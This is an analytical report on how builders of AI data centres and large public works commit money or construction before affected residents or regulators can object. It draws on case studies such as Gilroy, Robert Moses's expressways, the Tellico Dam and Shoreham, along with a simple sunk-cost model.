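# Starting Construction Before Opposition Can Form: Early Commitment in AI Infrastructure and Deployment

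## What it means to start before opposition can form

In April 2026, cranes and heavy machinery arrived on 56 acres of farmland in Gilroy, California, to build an Amazon data centre. The company had applied to the city in 2020, and the public comment period had ended in September 2024, according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *$2 billion Amazon data center approved without public meetings or votes* (2026). A schoolteacher told the city council that many if not most residents first heard of the project after construction began, according to TechRadar's *Amazon reportedly uses 45-year-old rules to get around AI data center opposition*.

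A data centre is a building full of computers, and the largest ones now train and run artificial intelligence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks them, counts 96 AI sites with a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts. New York City's demand peaks at about 11 gigawatts. Neighbours object to the noise, the water use and the load on the grid, but builders have often spent money and poured concrete before those objections reach anyone with the power to act on them. Railways and dams have been built this way, and companies release AI products in much the same way.

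Early commitment means spending, building or releasing before the affected public or a regulator has had a real chance to refuse. Four conditions have to hold:

1. People affected by the project oppose it, or the builder has good reason to expect that they will.
2. The builder commits before those people, or a regulator acting for them, have been able to consent or refuse.
3. Reversing the commitment would be costly in money, law or politics.
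4. The timing leaves objectors with less time, information or leverage than they would otherwise have had.

A project is a case of early commitment only if people would be likely to oppose it and construction starts before they can organize. A warehouse that nobody minds doesn't qualify, however fast it goes up. Neither does a factory that a town approves after open debate, even if nobody could afford to remove it later.

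Gilroy is harder to classify because the answer depends so much on what counts as a real chance to refuse. The City of Gilroy's *Notice of Availability Draft Environmental Impact Report (EIR)* (2024) named Amazon as the applicant and gave the street address, so the project was no secret. The city's zoning code already allowed data centres in that industrial district, and one official, the community development director, approved the project after a multiyear environmental review, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Amazon Data Center Approved Without Public Vote in California* (2026). The city council never voted on it. Amazon says it followed standard procedure, while residents say they elect a council to tell them about such things.

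Kambhammettu, who manages construction on the Gilroy project for Amazon Web Services, wrote that community opposition had added 24 months to permitting. If that is right, the story that the town noticed too late is incomplete, because some objectors found the file in time to slow the builder down. Gilroy residents had a slim chance to refuse.

### Intent and effect

The four conditions concern a builder's actions and their results, not the builder's motives. Builders may sometimes hurry to get ahead of opposition, as residents who watch a forest disappear in a few weeks tend to assume, but they also have other reasons to hurry.

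Electricity is the most obvious reason to start early. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* puts the wait for utility power at four years or more, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. A developer who waits for local consent before joining the queue falls behind one who doesn't. Customers add to the pressure, and Kambhammettu writes that a single late delivery hurts revenue targets and customer commitments. Rivals are also building quickly. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly built its first large site in 122 days after others had told it to expect two years.

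Idle capital is also expensive. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates a cost of $38 billion for each gigawatt of IT power (the power the computing equipment itself draws), including $26 billion for servers and networking. At an assumed 10 per cent cost of capital, a finished but unused gigawatt costs its owner $3.8 billion a year, or roughly $10 million a day.

These reasons explain some kinds of haste better than others. Idle capital explains why a builder rushes once the chips are on order, but it explains much less about haste in the months before a public hearing, when the developer has paid for little more than land options, engineers and lawyers. A four-year wait for power justifies applying early, but not keeping the project from the neighbours, since it leaves plenty of time to tell them.

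Few documents show whether a project was timed to get ahead of opposition. The best-known set comes from Farmington, Minnesota, where The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Emails show Farmington leaders tried to ‘offset the opposition’* (2025) drew on nearly 5,000 pages of city records. In May 2024 the city's development director asked an executive at Tract, the developer, how to "offset the opposition but without talking about a project", and he promised talking points. The director later said that the city was publicising only a rezoning request then, that the details of the data centre were still changing, and that cities commonly ask developers about likely objections. Her email shows that she wanted to blunt the opposition, but not that anyone set the timetable to get ahead of it. The council voted on the rezoning only in November, after several public hearings.

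Officials at Crusoe, the developer of a very large site in Abilene, Texas, told the state's grid operator that local outreach typically begins after the company has secured land and started arranging contractors and financing, The Texas Tribune reported. This is good evidence that commitment routinely comes before consent. But Crusoe gave no reason for doing things in that order, so the statement doesn't show that the company was trying to get ahead of opposition. Crusoe has since said that it is investing in earlier engagement.

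This report says that a builder acted to forestall opposition only when the builder, or an official who worked with it and knew its reasons, has explicitly linked a choice about timing, sequence or secrecy to the objections they expected. Where the evidence shows no more than a motive, speed and a convenient result, the sections below claim only that the timing narrowed the chance to object. This test will miss some builders who did act to forestall opposition. Public records laws generally cover a city's emails but not a private company's, so the people who best know the reasons for the timing seldom have to disclose them.

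### The stages of a project and who decides

A data centre in the United States goes through about nine stages. Builders overlap them, and the order shifts from state to state.

A developer usually starts with a land option, which is a paid right to buy a parcel later at an agreed price. The option requires only the landowner's and developer's agreement, and neither has to tell anyone. In Bells, north of Dallas, a realtor saw survey markers near his home and spent months searching property records and knocking on neighbours' doors. He got confirmation only when he drove 100 miles to a meeting about a different project and confronted the developer's chief executive.

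Next, the developer holds confidential talks with officials and the utility. City staff discuss tax terms and zoning, and the utility works out whether it can supply the power. In Pennsylvania, developers lobby officials months before a proposal becomes public, typically under nondisclosure agreements, according to DeSmog's *How Pennsylvania Governor's Office Helped Push for Huge Data Centers* (2026). The talks can also change local rules. In Festus, Missouri, officials knew of a possible project by August, but the public didn't hear about it until October. In between, the developer commented on regulations that the council later approved, according to Leader Publications' *Festus data center Sunshine Law requests stir controversy*.

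The public has the most say at the rezoning stage. An elected council votes, normally after a planning commission has held a hearing, and many residents first learn of the project from the hearing notice. By then the council may have its own stake in the project. KNAU (2026) reported that the council in Page, Arizona, approved the sale of city land to the developer for $7 million in October 2025, and that officials said residents could weigh in at the rezoning the following year.

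Some projects go ahead without a vote, as Amazon's did in Gilroy. Georgia has no statewide land-use category for data centres, and *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026) found that local governments there classify them as anything from warehousing to heavy industry. The same building may therefore need a public hearing in some counties but not others. Texas counties have no general zoning power. A commissioner in Grayson County, which includes Bells, told The Texas Tribune that nobody had presented the project to the county and that he was not sure anyone had to.

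The site plan fixes the layout, the access roads and the distance from neighbours. A planning commission or, as in Gilroy, a single official checks it against the code. The city or county building department then issues building permits without a hearing. Approvals at this stage can also give the developer a legal right to finish the project under the existing rules. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) describes how the timing of objections changes the debate. Before approval, a council is deciding whether the project should exist. After approval, it has to defend its decision, and discussion shifts towards the conditions placed on the project.

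Data centres generally need an air permit from a state or regional agency, because nearly all keep diesel generators for backup and some run gas turbines. In California, the state energy commission may act first. The California Energy Commission's *San Jose Data Center EIR* describes a project for which the commission led the environmental review, with the city and the regional air district to follow. Air permit files often contain blueprints and generator counts, so outsiders who check them may learn a project's true size for the first time.

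Once the builder clears the ground, people can see the project without filing a records request. In Bessemer, Alabama, a reporter for Marketplace's *Alabama residents weigh fighting or fleeing new data center* (2026) photographed a clearing less than a hundred yards from a row of homes. The clearing had not existed three weeks earlier.

When a site first gets power depends on the utility and the grid operator, unless the builder supplies its own. At least three of the seven American sites in Stargate, the $500 billion programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, will burn gas on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Avoiding that wait also removes years in which objectors might have organised.

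Expansion needs new permits, but by then the neighbours live beside a working campus and the local budget may rely on it. Opposition can still succeed at this stage, as when Lordstown, Ohio, banned future data centres after Stargate had chosen a site in the town.

In some other countries, a national agency or minister makes the main decision. American states can also take that decision away from a town by passing a law that overrides local rules.

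### How fast the largest sites go up

Epoch AI has the best public measurements of how long data centers take to go from the start of construction to first operation. It dates the start from the first land clearing or construction visible in satellite images or recorded in permits. It dates first operation from company statements, official documents or images of a finished building with its cooling and power equipment in place. When it has no more direct evidence, it assumes that a data hall begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished.

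The table lists the world's four largest AI sites by IT power, with dates from the group's pages on *Colossus 2*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*.

| Site | Clearing begins | First computers running | Months between | Latest IT power, and months since clearing began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (xAI) | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | 8 | 946 MW after 16 |
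| Stargate Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | May 2024 | Sept 2025 | 16 | 824 MW after 29 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | Feb 2024 | June 2025 | 16 | 1,037 MW after 32 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | Apr 2023 | Oct 2025 | 30 | 636 MW after 38 |

xAI's Colossus 2 site held an estimated $9.1 billion of buildings and equipment within eight months of the first land clearing, and $35.8 billion within sixteen. The project had a head start because the cleared land was next to an existing building.

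Local government moves more slowly than that. In March 2026 the council of Birmingham, Alabama, next door to Bessemer, voted unanimously to pause applications for the largest class of data centre for 180 days to write rules with public input. A builder who broke ground elsewhere on the day of the vote and kept pace with Colossus 2 would have had computers running less than two months after the pause ended. Miklian's study of 2,191 projects suggests that restrictions are most likely to stop construction when they are adopted within six months of a project's announcement.

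High-resolution images arrive irregularly, and Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Its forecasts have also been too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that New Carlisle would pass one gigawatt of total power in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. Epoch AI's later figures for computing load and overheads put those dates at about March, June and November.

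A larger problem is that Epoch AI lists only sites where construction has started and completion looks likely, so its times leave out projects that stalled or never started. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), from a company that sells satellite monitoring, gives some idea of how many projects fall behind. Developers had announced nearly 600 projects for 2026, but by April SynMax expected only about 200 to open that year. Among projects that broke ground, the median build had shortened by five months. Build times are also counted from land clearing, so they don't show how long residents had known about a project. At Gilroy, the paperwork took more than five years before the cranes arrived, and most of the time in which anyone could have objected fell in that period.

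Software makers commit early by gaining users and data rather than by clearing ground. A company that releases an AI product before any rule covers it soon has customers who have built their work around it, and it may have trained later models on what those customers typed. A regulator who acts afterwards has to take something away from people who use it every day.

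## How early spending protects a project: the record of large public works

An authority deciding whether a half-built project should continue faces a different calculation from the one it faced at the start. Suppose the project will bring a benefit B, net of the harm it does to other people, at a total cost C. Before construction begins, the authority should approve it only if B is larger than C. Once the builder has spent an amount s, the decision also depends on R, the cost of restoring the site if work stops, and v, the share of s that the owner can recover by reselling what the money bought or using it elsewhere.

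Finishing from that point costs another C − s and brings B. Stopping brings back vs and costs R. Finishing is therefore the better choice when B − (C − s) is greater than vs − R, which rearranges to:

s(1 − v) > C − B − R

The left side is the money that nobody can get back, and the right side is the loss the project would have made minus the cost of clearing up after it.

Suppose B = 90, C = 120 and R = 10, in millions of dollars. The project would lose $30 million, so an authority that knew these figures should refuse it. The right side of the formula is 20. If the owner can resell nothing, the project becomes worth finishing once spending passes $20 million, a sixth of the budget. If the owner can recover 60 per cent of its spending (v = 0.6), the threshold rises to $50 million. The table gives the value of each choice from that point on, excluding money already spent.

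| Spent so far | Finish | Stop, nothing resold | Stop, 60% recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −20 | −10 | −4 |
| 20 | −10 | −10 | +2 |
| 30 | 0 | −10 | +8 |
| 50 | +20 | −10 | +20 |
| 100 | +70 | −10 | +50 |

This spending doesn't make the project a good one. An authority that has spent 50 and goes on to finish ends up 30 worse off than if it had refused at the outset. It finishes anyway because it has nothing to resell, so stopping would leave it 60 worse off. Breaking ground also narrows the gap by more than the work costs. Before then there is nothing to restore, so R is zero and the gap to close is 30. The first day of clearing reduces the gap to 20, because stopping would then mean restoring the site.

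Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt, including $26 billion for servers and networking, which the owner can move to another site or sell. Most of the other $12 billion goes into things that stay put, such as building shells, land works, cooling plant and power lines. Suppose the owner could recover 80 per cent of the price of the servers and networking and nothing else. On a finished site v would be about 0.55. But the shell has to go up before the computers go in, so the first $12 billion would all be unrecoverable, and the next $26 billion would add only $5.2 billion to the unrecoverable total. A site with empty halls would already have about 70 per cent of the protection that the full $38 billion would give it.

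Those figures are rough. Land keeps its value, while chips lose theirs as better ones come out. A finished shell with a power connection might sell well to another data centre company, but that wouldn't help neighbours who object to a data centre.

The formula also adds everyone's gains and losses together. Suppose the B of 90 consists of 130 in revenue for the owner and 40 in harm to the neighbours. After the owner has spent 50, finishing is worth 60 to the owner, but the neighbours still lose 40 if the project opens, as they would have before the spending. The owner's spending gives a council that answers to those neighbours no reason to give in, unless stopping the project would cost the town something. The owner might claim compensation or abandon a half-dug site that the town would have to clear. In public works, the same government usually pays for the project and decides whether to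 finish it, so early spending should protect a dam or an expressway better than it protects a private data centre.

### Good and bad reasons to finish

In the formula, the amount already spent, s, matters only because it reduces the remaining bill. The sunk cost fallacy is the mistake of treating the lost money as a reason to continue. In the worked example, with nothing to resell, an authority that has spent 15 should stop, and it commits the fallacy if it continues because 15 is too much to waste. An authority that has spent 25 should continue. Outsiders would have trouble telling the two cases apart, because officials would cite the money already spent in both.

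The psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer ran the best-known test of the sunk cost fallacy in 1985. They sold season tickets for a university theatre and gave randomly chosen buyers a discount. People who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season. Barry Staw had described a related pattern, escalation of commitment, in 1976. In his experiment, business students played managers allocating research money within a company. Students who had made the first investment themselves, and then learned that it had gone badly, put more into the same division than students who had inherited someone else's bad choice. If officials behave like Staw's students, the person who approved a project is poorly placed to judge whether to stop it.

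Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, treats the two patterns as one bias and adds that anyone who understands it can use it on other people. His example is the film director Elia Kazan, who wrote in his autobiography that he would sign actors, build sets and start shooting in order to "get the studio in deep". After a few weeks, Kazan reckoned, the head of the studio could do little except scream, because he would lose money and face by suspending the film. Flyvbjerg attributes the tactic's success to the studio head's irrationality, but it could also work on a rational one. If the sets were worthless to anyone else and the finished film would earn more than the remaining cost of making it, the studio head was right to keep paying.

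Public agencies have written into their procedures a calculation that counts only future costs and benefits. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds many federal dams, had expected to finish one at Stonewall Jackson Lake in 1976 for $34.5 million. According to GAO's *Corps of Engineers' Benefit-Cost Computation for the Stonewall Jackson Lake Project* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors, the estimate had reached $189 million by 1981. The Corps had spent $40.5 million, more than the original budget, on design, land, and moving roads and utilities, but had not started the dam itself.

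When Congress authorised the project, the expected benefits were 1.7 times the costs. By the 1982 budget the ratio had fallen to 1.07, but since 1980 the Corps had given Congress only the ratio of remaining benefits to remaining costs. Ignoring interest, leaving out the $40.5 million already spent raises the ratio from 1.07 to roughly 1.36. The remaining ratio is the right one for deciding whether to continue, but it rises with every dollar the Corps spends, and a member of Congress who sees only that ratio can't tell that the benefits of the whole project barely exceed its costs.

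Congress argued about resale value too. The Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project linking the inland rivers with the Gulf of Mexico, was due to cost about $2 billion. At a U.S. Senate hearing, a senator pressed an Army general on how much money was sunk and what the land would fetch, because some people claimed that selling it would recover most of the spending. In effect, this was a dispute about v. GAO's *To Continue Or Halt The Tenn-Tom Waterway* estimated that halting would save more than $600 million, and weighed that against the yearly benefits of a finished waterway. By that estimate, after ten years of construction, Congress could still save less than a third of the total cost. The Corps finished the waterway a few years later.

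### Binding oneself on purpose

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how someone can gain by giving up his own options. The standard illustration is a general who burns the bridge behind his army. He can no longer retreat, and an enemy who knows this may decide the ground is not worth fighting for.

Early spending can work the same way. In the worked example, the builder moves first and the authority responds. If the builder spends nothing, the authority does best to refuse. If the builder first spends 21 on things that nobody can resell, the authority does best to let it finish. A builder who wants this result would buy concrete before computers, because computers can be resold, even though a careful investor would put off the spending that can't be recovered. The spending only affects the authority's decision if the authority knows about it by then.

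An official who starts building before the authority has decided risks taxpayers' money, and so has much less to lose personally than a private builder, who risks its own.

Robert Moses ran parks, bridges and highways in New York for 44 years. According to Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974), which Cortright quotes in *Wholly Moses*, a critical essay on highway finance, Moses drafted the law for the Triborough Bridge Authority, which built toll bridges, so that the authority could write its own powers into the bonds it sold. Legislators can repeal a law but can't rewrite a contract between other people, so once investors held the bonds, nobody could take those powers away without the consent of both Moses and the bondholders. Cortright objects to a similar Oregon bill, which would have let the state start several Portland highway projects, some of them not fully planned, and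 pledge future tolls to lenders.

### Moses and the first stake

Caro writes that Moses would often say, "Once you sink that first stake, they'll never make you pull it up." Caro explains that even a judge finds it hard to undo something physical, and a politician facing re-election finds it harder still. Legislators who had paid to start a project would have to pay to finish it, so it made sense to ask for little at first and understate the rest. National Review (2021) dates the lesson to the 1920s, when Moses was building parks on Long Island and had about $1 million of a $15 million fund to work with.

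Caro attributes the line about the stake to Moses himself. The reasoning about misleading legislators is Caro's summary of how Moses thought, and Moses objected vehemently to Caro's portrait of him. The evidence that Moses started projects early so that they could not be refused is therefore good but second-hand.

The Cross-Bronx Expressway is the best evidence for the tactic. New York's Board of Estimate, which consisted of the mayor and other elected officials, approved the road in concept in 1946 and then approved the land seizures in phases. By 1953 both ends were finished. About 1,400 families lived along the mile and a quarter of the route between them, in Tremont. The Bronx borough president offered a compromise that would have taken parkland and a bus terminal instead of their homes. Robert Moses threatened to abandon the half-built road, and the board approved his route the following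 year. Two stretches of expressway separated by city streets are worth little, so v was low and finishing the road was worth a great deal.

The families had known for years that crews were at work elsewhere in the Bronx. Lillian Edelstein, who led the opposition, told Caro that people kept hearing about the road and eventually stopped believing in it. Like the residents of Gilroy, they could have found out in time, but when they organised they were arguing about a gap in a partly built road. An essay in City Journal, a conservative magazine, concedes that approving the road in phases effectively prevented neighbourhoods from coordinating with one another, though this doesn't establish that anyone chose the phases for that purpose.

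The same essay dissents most sharply from Caro, arguing that Moses carried out what elected officials, business leaders and newspapers already wanted. A 1929 regional plan, on which he had no influence, had proposed thousands of miles of roads, including an expressway across the Bronx. If that is right, the first stake explains less than Caro thought, because officials who want a road will finish it without being trapped into it.

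The plan also included two expressways across Manhattan, which Moses never built. In 1956, after the Board of Estimate had already rejected one of them, his deputy told him that he was "rushing it" and that they had no funds. Moses gave his age as the reason for his hurry, writing back that he didn't expect to be around forever. With no construction started and the public turning against highways, both Manhattan roads were abandoned, while the Bronx road from the same plan, whose ends were already built, was completed. The comparison favours starting early, but not conclusively, because the Manhattan fights came later, when neighbourhood opponents had learned to put pressure on elected officials instead of Moses.

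Historians have also defended Moses's speed. In Columbia Magazine's *Bob the Builder*, the historian Kenneth Jackson argues that life in the region would be much worse without Moses's bridges, tunnels and expressways, and that endless argument doesn't save the public money. Hilary Ballon, who curated a set of exhibitions on Moses, points out in the same article that a road can hurt one neighbourhood and still be good for the city. Both acknowledge his brutality. Another City Journal essay, by a retired city planner, recounts how environmental reviews and a long public procedure for land use later added many points at which someone could say no, and the city has not built a new limited-access highway since the 1980s. Barr (2024), who writes about New York's buildings, argues that fear of another Moses has given local groups a veto that now blocks housing and flood defences, a problem that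 any case for ruling out early construction has to address.

### The hole and the low estimate

In his newspaper column on 28 July 2013, former San Francisco mayor Willie Brown advised breaking ground early and digging until the hole was "so big, there's no alternative" to paying for the rest of the project. The city's new Transbay Terminal was about $300 million over budget, and Brown told readers not to be shocked, because "we always knew" that the estimate was too low. He called the first budget on such projects "really just a down payment". Flyvbjerg (2014) reprints the passage in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* and remarks that insiders say this easily in private but almost never in print.

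Brown did connect digging early to a refusal he expected, writing that people would never approve anything if they knew the real cost from the start. But this was a general remark by a columnist who had left the mayor's office nine years earlier, and he named no meeting at which anyone decided to dig early.

A low estimate can win approval for a project, and an early start can then protect it from cancellation. Suppose the builder in the worked example announces a cost of 80 when the true figure is 120. The authority approves the project because the benefits are 90. It learns the true cost only after 40 has been spent. Finishing will now cost 80 and bring 90, while stopping will cost 10 for the site, so the authority finishes a project it would have refused had it known the true cost at the start.

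The overrun in that example is 50 per cent, and Flyvbjerg describes overruns of up to 50 per cent as common. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the final cost of 258 transport projects with the estimate at the time of the decision to build. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 per cent of cases, and the average overrun was 28 per cent. The average was 44.7 per cent for rail, 33.8 for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4 for roads. Flyvbjerg's later figures cover 2,062 projects of eight kinds and include benefits. The average rail project cost 1.40 times its estimate and delivered 0.66 of its forecast benefits. At those averages, a rail line would break even only if its forecast benefits were more than twice its forecast costs. For roads, the ratio would need to be only about 1.3. These thresholds are approximate because the cost and benefit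 averages come from overlapping sets of projects of different sizes.

People disagree much more about why the estimates are low than about whether they are. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors reasoned that honest mistakes would fall on both sides of the true cost and would shrink as forecasters learned. Since the errors ran mostly one way, they concluded that lying explained them best. They wrote that they had not conclusively proved this, and that doing so would require asking a large number of forecasters about their intentions.

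In 2003, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo disputed the inference that a steady error in one direction shows deception. They argued that experts don't reliably learn from their own mistakes or other people's, so optimism alone could produce the same pattern. Flyvbjerg and Kahneman later agreed that both causes operate, with deception more likely to dominate when the stakes and the political pressure are high. That seems reasonable, but it means that an overrun alone can't establish intent in any particular case.

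Project promoters also object that designs change between the decision to build and the opening, and that a safer or larger project costs more. The first light rail line in Los Angeles, for example, gained better crossings, fences and sidewalks along the way. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors reply that promoters often leave such items out at first because including them would make the project harder to get approved. They have evidence for this from earlier studies, but the data on the 258 projects aren't enough to determine how often it happens.

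The study has a bigger gap on the question of early commitment, because it measured actual cost at completion and so includes only finished projects. It can't be used to estimate how often a rising bill leads to a project being cancelled, or how many authorities would have refused at the true price. Brown's hole doesn't always work, because an authority can still sensibly stop if the remaining bill is larger than the benefit plus the cost of restoring the site. California's high-speed railway shows how large that bill can get. Voters approved the first bonds in 2008, when the price was under $40 billion. About eight years after the vote, a City Journal article on the railway and Brown's column recounted that the price had risen to $118 billion before the governor cut it to $64 billion. The state chose to build the easier northern route first and leave the mountains north of Los Angeles for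 later, so digging in the valley did little to reduce the most uncertain part of the cost.

The economist Albert Hirschman made the best case for starting a project without knowing how hard it will be. He argued in 1967 that people underestimate both the difficulty of large projects and their own ability to solve problems. The two errors roughly cancel out, so good projects get built that a cautious planner would have rejected. The usual example is the Sydney Opera House, which cost 15 times its estimate and which few Australians would now give up. In terms of the formula, B was much larger than anyone had estimated, and people voting honestly on the early figures would have wrongly rejected the project.

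Flyvbjerg answers that Hirschman looked at only 11 projects and admitted to a colleague that he had chosen to emphasise unexpected successes. Across 786 projects with data on benefits, average benefits were slightly below forecast. The projects that win funding this way are also the ones with the most flattering estimates, and they crowd out better projects with honest ones. Flyvbjerg is right about the averages, although his figures may miss a benefit that nobody forecast, such as a building becoming the symbol of a country. He and his colleagues also found that each extra year of construction is associated with about 4.6 percentage points more cost overrun. He recommends planning slowly and then building fast, whereas early commitment cuts the planning short.

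### Locked in before the vote

A project can become hard to stop before construction begins. *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010) examines two Dutch railways, using mainly the records of a parliamentary inquiry. One was the Betuweroute, a freight line of about 160 kilometres from the port of Rotterdam towards Germany, and the other was the Dutch part of a high-speed line from Amsterdam to Brussels and Paris. The formal decision to build both came in 1996, but the paper places the last moment at which the government could have turned back in 1992, when the cabinet opened a national planning procedure for each line.

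They looked for four signs: sunk costs in time or money, a need to justify earlier decisions, escalating commitment, and the closing off of alternatives. They found most of these on the freight line. The government had agreed the link with Germany and put the line in its transport plan before studying other options, and never properly considered shipping more freight by river. When critics attacked the economics, the cabinet ordered more research and opened the planning procedure at the same time. The parliamentary inquiry, which had access to the records, concluded that opening the procedure made the decision harder to reverse and that the cabinet had intended this. That was the inquiry's finding, not an admission by the cabinet.

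The size of the overrun depends on which decision date is used. Measured from 1996, the freight line cost 12.7 per cent more than planned; measured from 1992, it cost 64.6 per cent more. For the high-speed line, the overruns were 110 per cent and 404 per cent. Given its final cost of €7.17 billion, its estimate must have risen from about €1.4 billion to €3.4 billion between 1992 and 1996. Parliament therefore had a much more realistic estimate when it formally decided, but if the researchers are right, it could no longer really reject the project by then.

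The 1992 date for lock-in is the weak point. Construction had not started, and politicians had mostly invested time and reputation. The lower chamber debated the freight line in 1994, a new commission reviewed it, and parliament could legally have voted it down. Cantarelli and colleagues infer that parliament couldn't do so politically, partly from the fact that it didn't. They also build the conclusion into their definition of lock-in as over-commitment to an inefficient project, which excludes a government that stuck to a good railway for the same reasons. Their two railways, chosen because they were large and well documented, can show how lock-in happens but not how often. They accept that early commitment can be useful when it cuts delay, and that it does harm when it becomes a refusal to reconsider.

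### Tellico, Zwentendorf and Shoreham

If the formula were all that mattered, opponents would almost never stop a finished project. When s equals C, nothing is left to pay and the project only has to be switched on. Stopping then makes sense only if B is less than vs − R. If little can be resold, B has to be negative, meaning that running the project would do more harm than good. A few opponents have won at that late stage, though some of them later lost.

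The Tellico Dam in Tennessee is unusually informative because a court, a panel of senior officials and Congress each ruled on it when it was almost complete. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, began building it in 1967. In 1973 a zoologist found the snail darter, a three-inch fish, in the stretch of river that the reservoir would flood. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act a few months later, and in 1975 the government listed the fish as endangered. TVA kept building. It told congressional committees that the Act didn't cover a dam more than half finished when the law took effect, and Congress kept funding the project.

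The trial judge in the Tellico Dam case accepted that the reservoir would probably wipe out the snail darter, a small fish, but refused to stop the dam. It was about 80 per cent complete, and about $53 million of the $78 million spent was unrecoverable, so v, the recoverable share, was about a third. He wrote that a project could become "so near completion and so incapable of modification" that a court should not apply a later law to it. The appeals court reversed him, holding that whether a dam was 50 or 90 per cent complete had no bearing on how much harm the loss of a species would do. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that ruling by six votes to three in *TVA v. Hill* (1978). By then Congress had spent more than $100 million and the dam was ready for TVA to close its gates, but the majority found no exception in the Endangered Species Act for projects already under way and declined to weigh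 the money against the fish.

Congress responded by creating a committee of senior officials with power to grant exemptions. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused one for Tellico. Charles Schultze, President Carter's chief economic adviser, pointed out that the dam was about 95 per cent complete and its benefits still didn't cover the cost of finishing it, partly because the farmland it would flood was valuable. According to a comparison published by San José State University, TVA had counted $8.1 million a year for new jobs in 1968, about half of the dam's total estimated benefits. The study prepared for the committee counted nothing for jobs or for the rise in land values that TVA had expected.

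The committee concluded that Tellico failed even the forward-looking test, the one that early spending makes easiest to pass. Congress still attached an exemption to a spending bill in September 1979, the president signed it, and TVA closed the dam's gates that November. Congress had funded the dam every year since 1967 and, much like Staw's students, continued to back its earlier decision.

Austria's only nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, was completed but has never run. Construction began in 1972. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who wanted the plant, put it to a national referendum on 5 November 1978, and 50.5 per cent voted against. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month. The owners kept the plant in working order for several years in case the decision was reversed, and German power stations of the same design later took some of its parts. The margin was about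 30,000 votes out of more than three million, and Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which probably brought out some of his opponents. Such a close result doesn't show that Austrians had firmly decided the money didn't matter. But they were voting on whether to run the plant, and the cost of building it was the same either way.

The Shoreham reactor on Long Island, New York, cost more than $5 billion, compared with an early estimate of about $75 million. The Long Island Lighting Company was well into building it when the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led federal regulators to require emergency plans for the area around every reactor. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that its part of the island could not be evacuated safely and refused to take part in a plan. Governor Mario Cuomo backed the county.

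The company finished the Shoreham reactor anyway and ran it at low power from 1985, which made parts of it radioactive and raised R, the cost of clearing up. In 1989 it agreed to hand the plant to the state for one dollar in return for higher electricity rates, and the plant never went into commercial service. Flyvbjerg lists a study of Shoreham by Jerry Ross and Staw among the best accounts of escalation. The company kept increasing its commitment for two decades, but the people who refused to cooperate had not spent the money and had no earlier decision to defend.

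Opponents at all three sites objected to operation. They feared the loss of a species, a reactor accident or a failed evacuation, and spending earlier does not reduce those harms. Opponents of the Cross-Bronx Expressway, by contrast, objected to losing their homes to construction, and by 1953 most of that harm had already happened to other people along the route.

Each project also had a separate last step, such as closing the gates or licensing the reactor for full power, that someone other than the builder controlled. In Austria that was the electorate, and on Long Island it was the county and the state. At Tellico the courts controlled it until Congress changed the law, and Tellico was the only one of the three to open. Stopping was also expensive. Long Island's electricity customers paid for a plant that gave them no power, and the company gave up only after the state promised to restore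 its finances. These three cases are famous because such endings are unusual, so they can't be used to estimate how often such endings happen. Few books are written about projects that are quietly abandoned at an early stage.

A data centre is seldom complete before it starts running. Companies fill the halls one at a time, so at the largest sites the first computers start work while crews are still putting up the other buildings. Opponents therefore have no final step to block unless a permit or a grid connection is still outstanding.

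## Keeping projects confidential until commitments are made

The easiest time to stop a data centre is before construction starts, but people can't object to a project they haven't heard of. While a project stays confidential, the developer can secure land, power, tax terms and sometimes the votes it needs.

Secrecy usually starts when developers seek land. In March 2025, three men offered Timothy Grosser, a doctor in Mason County, Kentucky, $10 million for his 250-acre farm, 35 times what he had paid for it in 1988. One of them said he represented a Fortune 100 company but would not name it or himself. He asked Grosser to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the signer to reveal a project or the company behind it. Grosser refused. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) reports that 20 residents received offers and 18 signed contracts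 to sell if the project went ahead. One family asked to be released after neighbours told them the land was for a data centre. Officials first mentioned a data centre at a public meeting five months after Grosser refused.

Officials sign NDAs too, often with a shell company that stands in for the real developer. Kainz reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states and found that in most cases officials had signed NDAs and dealt with what looked like shell companies. In Virginia, the sociologist Eric Bonds found NDAs in 25 of 31 localities with existing or proposed data centres, and he thinks the true figure is higher. Some agreements require officials to warn the company before releasing any records, so that it can try to stop the release.

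A city council may still have to vote in public on parts of a confidential deal, but it can do so without revealing what the deal is for. Beaver Dam, a Wisconsin city of 16,000, kept a project hidden this way for 14 months, according to Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* (2026). On 1 December 2023, the city's development corporation signed an NDA with a shell company called Balloonist LLC. The NDA barred the corporation from disclosing even that a project existed. In July 2024, the council voted 12–0 for a predevelopment agreement with a second shell company, Degas LLC. In November, it created a special tax district to help fund the development.

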